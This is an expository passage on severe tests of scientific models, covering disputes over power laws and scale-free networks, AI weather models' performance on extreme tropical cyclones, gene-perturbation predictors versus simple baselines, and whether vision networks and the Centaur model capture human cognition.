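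A model's unexpected result may be correct. Wakeland and Hoarfrost predicted what each run would show before starting it. In every earlier run, the volume of blood in the veins had fallen when the pressure in the skull rose. When they made it harder for blood to leave the skull, both rose together. On reflection, they decided the model was right, because blood that cannot get out collects in the veins and adds to the pressure. The explanation is plausible, but measuring blood volume in patients would be a better test.

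## What have tests aimed at one error found that overall fit missed?

Tests aimed at one error have exposed serious faults in models whose overall fit looked excellent. Many supposed power laws fit the data no better than other curves, and a weather model with good global scores failed on storms stronger than any in its training data. Similar tests have found faults in models of gene activity and human vision. Defenders of these models have offered some good replies.

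### Straight lines that were not power laws

A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Small values are then common, and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x) = -\alpha \log x + \text{constant}$$

which is a straight line. Ever since Vilfredo Pareto studied the distribution of wealth in the late 19th century, researchers have plotted data on logarithmic axes and announced a power law if the points fell roughly on a line.

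Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how little such a plot proves. They drew 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a log-normal, in which the logarithm of $x$ follows a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight. The log-normal is especially hard to recognise because its slope on logarithmic axes is

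$$-1 - \frac{\ln x - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ln x$. With the values they used, $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 2$, the slope changes only from −1.6 at $x = 15$ to −2.2 at $x = 150$. A line fitted to such a gentle curve can account for nearly all the variation, so a high score for the fit is very weak evidence of a power law.

Their own test starts by finding the value $x_{\min}$ above which a power law fits best, since few real quantities follow one all the way down. The tester then estimates the exponent from the values above that point. If $m$ is the average of $\ln(x/x_{\min})$ over these values, the estimate is

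$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

The tester measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The tester then simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new curve to each, and measures the same gap. Refitting keeps the comparison fair, because fitting a curve to data brings it closer to them. The power law fails if at most 10% of the simulated gaps are larger than the real one. If it passes, the tester compares the power law's likelihood with those of rival distributions.

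Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed, including the intensities of Californian earthquakes, the sizes of forest fires and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 passed, but often this was weak evidence for a power law. The data set on wars, for instance, had only 115 values, 70 of them above $x_{\min}$. In simulations with 100 or fewer values, the average p-value was too high to reject a power law even when the data came from an exponential or log-normal distribution.

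The comparison with rival distributions was harder to pass. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* fitted a power law very well and had no plausible alternative. The log-normal remained possible for every data set except the sizes of web downloads, which had also failed the test for a power law.

### Are most networks scale-free?

The longest argument has been about networks. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the number of links a node has, called its degree, followed a power law in three very different networks. They explained this by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Researchers call networks with a power-law degree distribution scale-free, and Holme (2019) recalls in *Rare and everywhere* that many papers soon claimed to have found more of them.

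The claim matters for epidemics because the number of people each new case exposes depends on the average of the squared number of contacts. If the exponent is between 2 and 3, that average grows without limit as the network gets larger. In an infinitely large network of this kind, even a barely infectious disease could reach a large share of the population.

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) set out to build "a severe test" of the claim, citing Mayo's 1996 book. They collected 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, social life and information. Some networks had more than one degree distribution (a network of followers has one for links received and another for links sent), which gave 3,662 distributions to test. The categories get stricter from Weakest to Strongest.

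| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival fits better than a power law, in at least half of the network's distributions | 46% |
| Weakest | A power law passes the simulation test in at least half | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, and the power law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half | 10% |
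| Strongest | As Strong, but in at least 90% of the distributions, with no better rival in at least 95% | 4% |
| Not scale-free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48% of networks and significantly worse in 12%. Neither fitted significantly better in the rest. No social network reached the Strong category, though 28% of technological ones did.

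The result partly depends on the choice of networks. Fungal and slime mould networks made up 28% of the collection, and all of them failed. These organisms grow across a surface, so there was little reason to expect their networks to follow a power law. Leaving them out raises the share of networks in the Weakest category from 29% to 40%, but the share in the Strongest only from 4% to 5%.

The top category is also hard to enter. The simulation test wrongly rejects a true power law 10% of the time, so a network with four independent distributions, all true power laws, has a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) of passing all four tests. Broido and Clauset also tried a much more lenient rule that required only one suitable distribution. The share of networks in the top category then rose to 18%, so the strict rule explains part of the low figure, but most networks still did not qualify.

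Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, answering the preprint of that study, made a deeper objection. They argued that real networks can no more follow a pure power law than objects on Earth can move without friction. They would also count distributions of the form

$$P(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where $k$ is the degree and $\ell(k)$ is a factor that changes ever more slowly as $k$ grows. Even preferential attachment does not give a pure power law. In its simplest version, $P(k)$ is proportional to $1/[k(k+1)(k+2)]$. Compared with the pure law $k^{-3}$ that it approaches, this is 67% too low at $k = 2$, 24% too low at $k = 10$ and 3% too low at $k = 100$. Dropping the small degrees, as Broido and Clauset did, removes much of the discrepancy but never all of it.

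Voitalov and colleagues examined 115 networks using three methods that estimate the exponent under this wider definition, and classed 49% of the undirected ones as power-law. But they also explain that nobody can test whether a network meets the definition. It concerns only what happens as the degree grows without limit, so the distribution may take any shape up to any finite degree, however large, and any finite set of data is compatible with the definition. A claim that no data could count against cannot pass a severe test, so the 49% is the share of undirected networks whose estimated exponents fell within a chosen range. Voitalov and colleagues call the limit of that range, an exponent of 5, "completely arbitrary".

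Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, found something that can be tested. No node can have more links than there are other nodes, so even a scale-free network must depart from a power law at the highest degrees. If size is the only cause, the share of nodes with degree at least $k$ in a network of $N$ nodes should be

$$P(k,N) = k^{-\gamma} f(kN^{d})$$

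with the same function $f$ for every $N$. The team made smaller versions of each network by deleting nodes at random, then checked whether the rescaled curves for all sizes coincided. All 1,000 networks simulated by preferential attachment passed, 98% of them by the strict standard. Of 185 real networks, 27% passed by the strict standard, another 23% passed by a looser one, and 50% failed.

This test has good power to detect scale-free networks, but it can also classify a network as scale-free when it isn't. Serafino and colleagues found that it could hardly distinguish power laws from log-normals with a very large spread. A pass is therefore good evidence against a narrow distribution but not against a broad log-normal. This matters because the log-normal fit better than the power law in nearly half of Broido and Clauset's networks.

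A third group of critics questioned the test's assumption that values are independent. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, simulated values that followed an exact power law but each depended on the one before. The standard test rejected the power law nearly every time. By their estimate, 100,000 such values were equivalent to only about 245 independent ones, so chance produced much larger gaps between the data and the law than the test allowed for. When they shuffled the values and tested samples of about that size, the false alarm rate fell to the intended 5%.

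They then applied the correction to real data. An established law for the magnitudes of earthquakes in Southern California had failed the standard test but now passed. A power law for the links between parts of the Internet still failed, so dependence cannot explain every failure. This is only one network, though, and the size of the correction depends on how the researchers sampled it.

Holme attributes much of the quarrel to two ideas of what a scale-free network is. Some researchers mean an ideal that a growing network approaches, while others mean a property of the network they have measured. Data can test only the second idea, and by that standard the claim that most networks are scale-free has failed. Even the more generous methods used by critics of this conclusion accept only about half of networks as scale-free.

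Estimates of the exponent are also less reliable than they appear. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) refitted 3,440 degree distributions from Broido and Clauset's collection. Many nodes often share the degree at which the fitted range begins, and some fitting methods include only some of those nodes. In 9.9% of the fits, the proportion of these nodes included determined whether the estimated exponent implied a finite or an infinite variance. In a physics co-authorship network, Wang's estimate of the exponent fell from 6.05 to 3.02 when the search for the starting degree covered a narrower range. Before using such an exponent to predict how an epidemic spreads, researchers should check whether other fitting methods give a similar value.

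Clauset and colleagues point out that a network engineer may need to know only that very large values are fairly common. The exact shape of the distribution matters more to someone trying to infer how the network grew, but even then it is weak evidence, because several mechanisms can produce a power law.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Machine-learned weather models forecast from patterns in decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Their makers usually report the average error over the whole globe, and by that measure the models do very well. Such an average can hide large errors in rare events, as in the example of the river that seldom flooded. If the error is five times as large in a storm covering 0.1% of the map as elsewhere, the root-mean-square error rises by only about 1%.

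Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) suspected that an AI weather model could not forecast a storm stronger than those it had learned from. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they trained one version of the model FourCastNet on all the data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested both on Category 5 storms.

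The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The version trained on all the data served as a control. If both had failed equally, the cause might have been the model's design rather than the missing storms. The team also trained a version without the strong cyclones from a single ocean basin. It retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

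Rare paths, like rare strength, can cause forecast errors. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined forecasts from another model, Pangu-Weather, for 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better overall than physics-based models did, but that average hid its worse performance on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

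Newer models have since done well on real hurricanes. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center, and its model predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic storms very accurately.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) addresses the worry that Sun and colleagues raised. It tests three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The models in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally, so their good global scores do not hide a general weakness with cyclones.

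These successes are consistent with Sun and colleagues' result. Most hurricanes resemble earlier ones somewhere in the world, and the new models' training data included both strong and weak storms. Forecasting hurricanes well therefore severely tests the models on ordinary storms, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would handle a storm beyond anything on record. The original experiment used an older model, though, and newer designs might extrapolate better. Repeating the experiment with a newer model, trained once with the strongest cyclones and once without them, would be a far better test than waiting for an unprecedented storm.

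### Gene models and very simple baselines

When biologists switch off a gene, the activity of many other genes changes. They can't test every combination of genes, so a model that could predict the changes would save a lot of laboratory work. In 2023 *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that a deep-learning model, GEARS, did this better than another deep-learning model, a method that spread each effect through an estimated network of genes, and a baseline that predicted no change. The data included two large experiments in which biologists had altered 1,543 and 1,092 genes one at a time, and the team tested GEARS on genes held out of training.

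Beating "no change" is easy if most alterations have similar effects, for example because they all stress the cell. Suppose this common response accounts for three quarters of the variation in how strongly different genes react, and the rest is specific to the altered gene. Someone who always predicts the common response will then achieve a correlation of $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87, with the real changes, without knowing which gene the biologists altered.

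Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, therefore compared deep-learning models with deliberately simple rivals. They tested five foundation models, which first train on large collections of general cell data, and two other deep-learning models. For two genes altered together, a natural baseline just adds the separate effects:

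$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_0 + (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the activity of a gene in an unaltered cell, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after altering gene A or gene B alone. The formula contains no interaction between A and B, although interactions are the main reason to want a more complicated model. None of the seven models outperformed the baselines.

A baseline of this kind helps to estimate a test's severity. The claim under test is that a model has learned how particular genes affect the cell, and the baseline's score indicates how well a model could do if that claim were false. If the model scores about the same as the baseline, its good score was likely whether or not the claim is true, so the score is hardly evidence for the claim.

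Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten data sets and found that the averages did about as well. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) presented a simple method that outperformed the best deep-learning models. Developers have started to test their own models against these tougher baselines. For example, *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* includes the linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

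The dispute has since moved to how to score the predictions. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* reports correlations over all genes and over only the top 20, and scores predicted changes in activity separately from predicted levels. These choices matter because some genes are always far more active than others. If the normal differences between genes have 100 times the variance of the changes, predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.995 with the final levels, even though it is useless for learning what changed.

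A model can also have a larger error than a baseline and still be more useful. Suppose altering one gene raises a target's activity by 1 unit and altering another lowers it by 1. A baseline that predicts the average, zero, for both has a mean squared error of 1. A model that predicts +2.5 and −2.5 has a mean squared error of 2.25, but it correctly identifies which gene to alter, and that may be all a laboratory needs to choose its next experiment.

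*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, reports that several recent benchmarks found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use, which is sound advice if researchers choose before they see the scores. The original finding still holds for the models and measures in that study. Anyone who claims that a newer model has learned gene-specific effects should show that it beats an average on a measure that requires learning those effects.

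### Do vision networks see as people do?

By the early 2020s, many researchers considered deep neural networks the best models of human vision. The networks could recognise objects in photographs, and predicted people's mistakes and brain cell activity better than other models. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, 2022) objected that comparing predictions in this way did not show which features of an image made them accurate. A network might rely on quite different features from those people use.

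Suppose one system identifies animals only by shape and another only by texture. Each could correctly identify 95% of ordinary photographs, because a cat usually has both the shape and the fur of a cat. The two systems would then agree on at least 90% of the photographs. An experimenter can distinguish them with a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin. Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a test of this kind in 2019 and found that people mostly relied on shape, while standard networks mostly relied on texture.

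Bowers and colleagues (2023) made the connection with Mayo's idea explicit in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*. They argued that severe tests are especially important for networks, which have a huge number of adjustable parameters and may solve the same task in many ways. Psychologists have spent decades devising experiments that change one feature of an image at a time, and *MindSet* (2024) collected some of these in a toolbox that anyone can use to test a network.

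Defenders replied that a failure counts against a particular network, not against neural networks in general. In 2023, Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described such networks as a language in which researchers can express many hypotheses. The texture experiment supports this point, because when Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on pictures with misleading textures, it relied much more on shape. James DiCarlo and colleagues added that a serious rival must be able to process actual images, which most psychological theories cannot do, and that everyone should evaluate models on a common set of tests.

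None of this justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high prediction score. But the two sides' proposals fit together well. A common set of tests could include the controlled experiments, with a separate score for each, so that success on ordinary photographs could not make up for a failure on shape.

### Centaur and the human mind

The argument resumed in 2025 over Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues had trained further on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychological experiments. They presented it as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure, which is evidence that it had not merely memorised the originals.

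*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. A model could presumably be trained in the same way on any behaviour, including non-human behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that does not could appear equivalent if only their outputs are compared. On this view, Centaur's makers assume that behaving like a person is enough to count as a model of the mind, and need to defend that assumption.

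Bowers and colleagues also tested whether Centaur shares a well-known limit of human memory. Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could recall strings many times longer. A psychologist who wants to explain why memory has this limit would learn little from a model without it, however well the model predicts choices in other experiments.

Whether this disqualifies Centaur depends on what it is used for. A researcher can use it to estimate how people will choose in a planned experiment without knowing how it works, provided the experiment resembles those on which it has done well. The stronger claim, that Centaur captures human cognition, is still disputed in 2026. To support that claim, its defenders would need experiments in which a system that thinks as people do should behave differently from one that only imitates their choices. In those experiments,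 Centaur would have to make the same mistakes as people without having trained on them.
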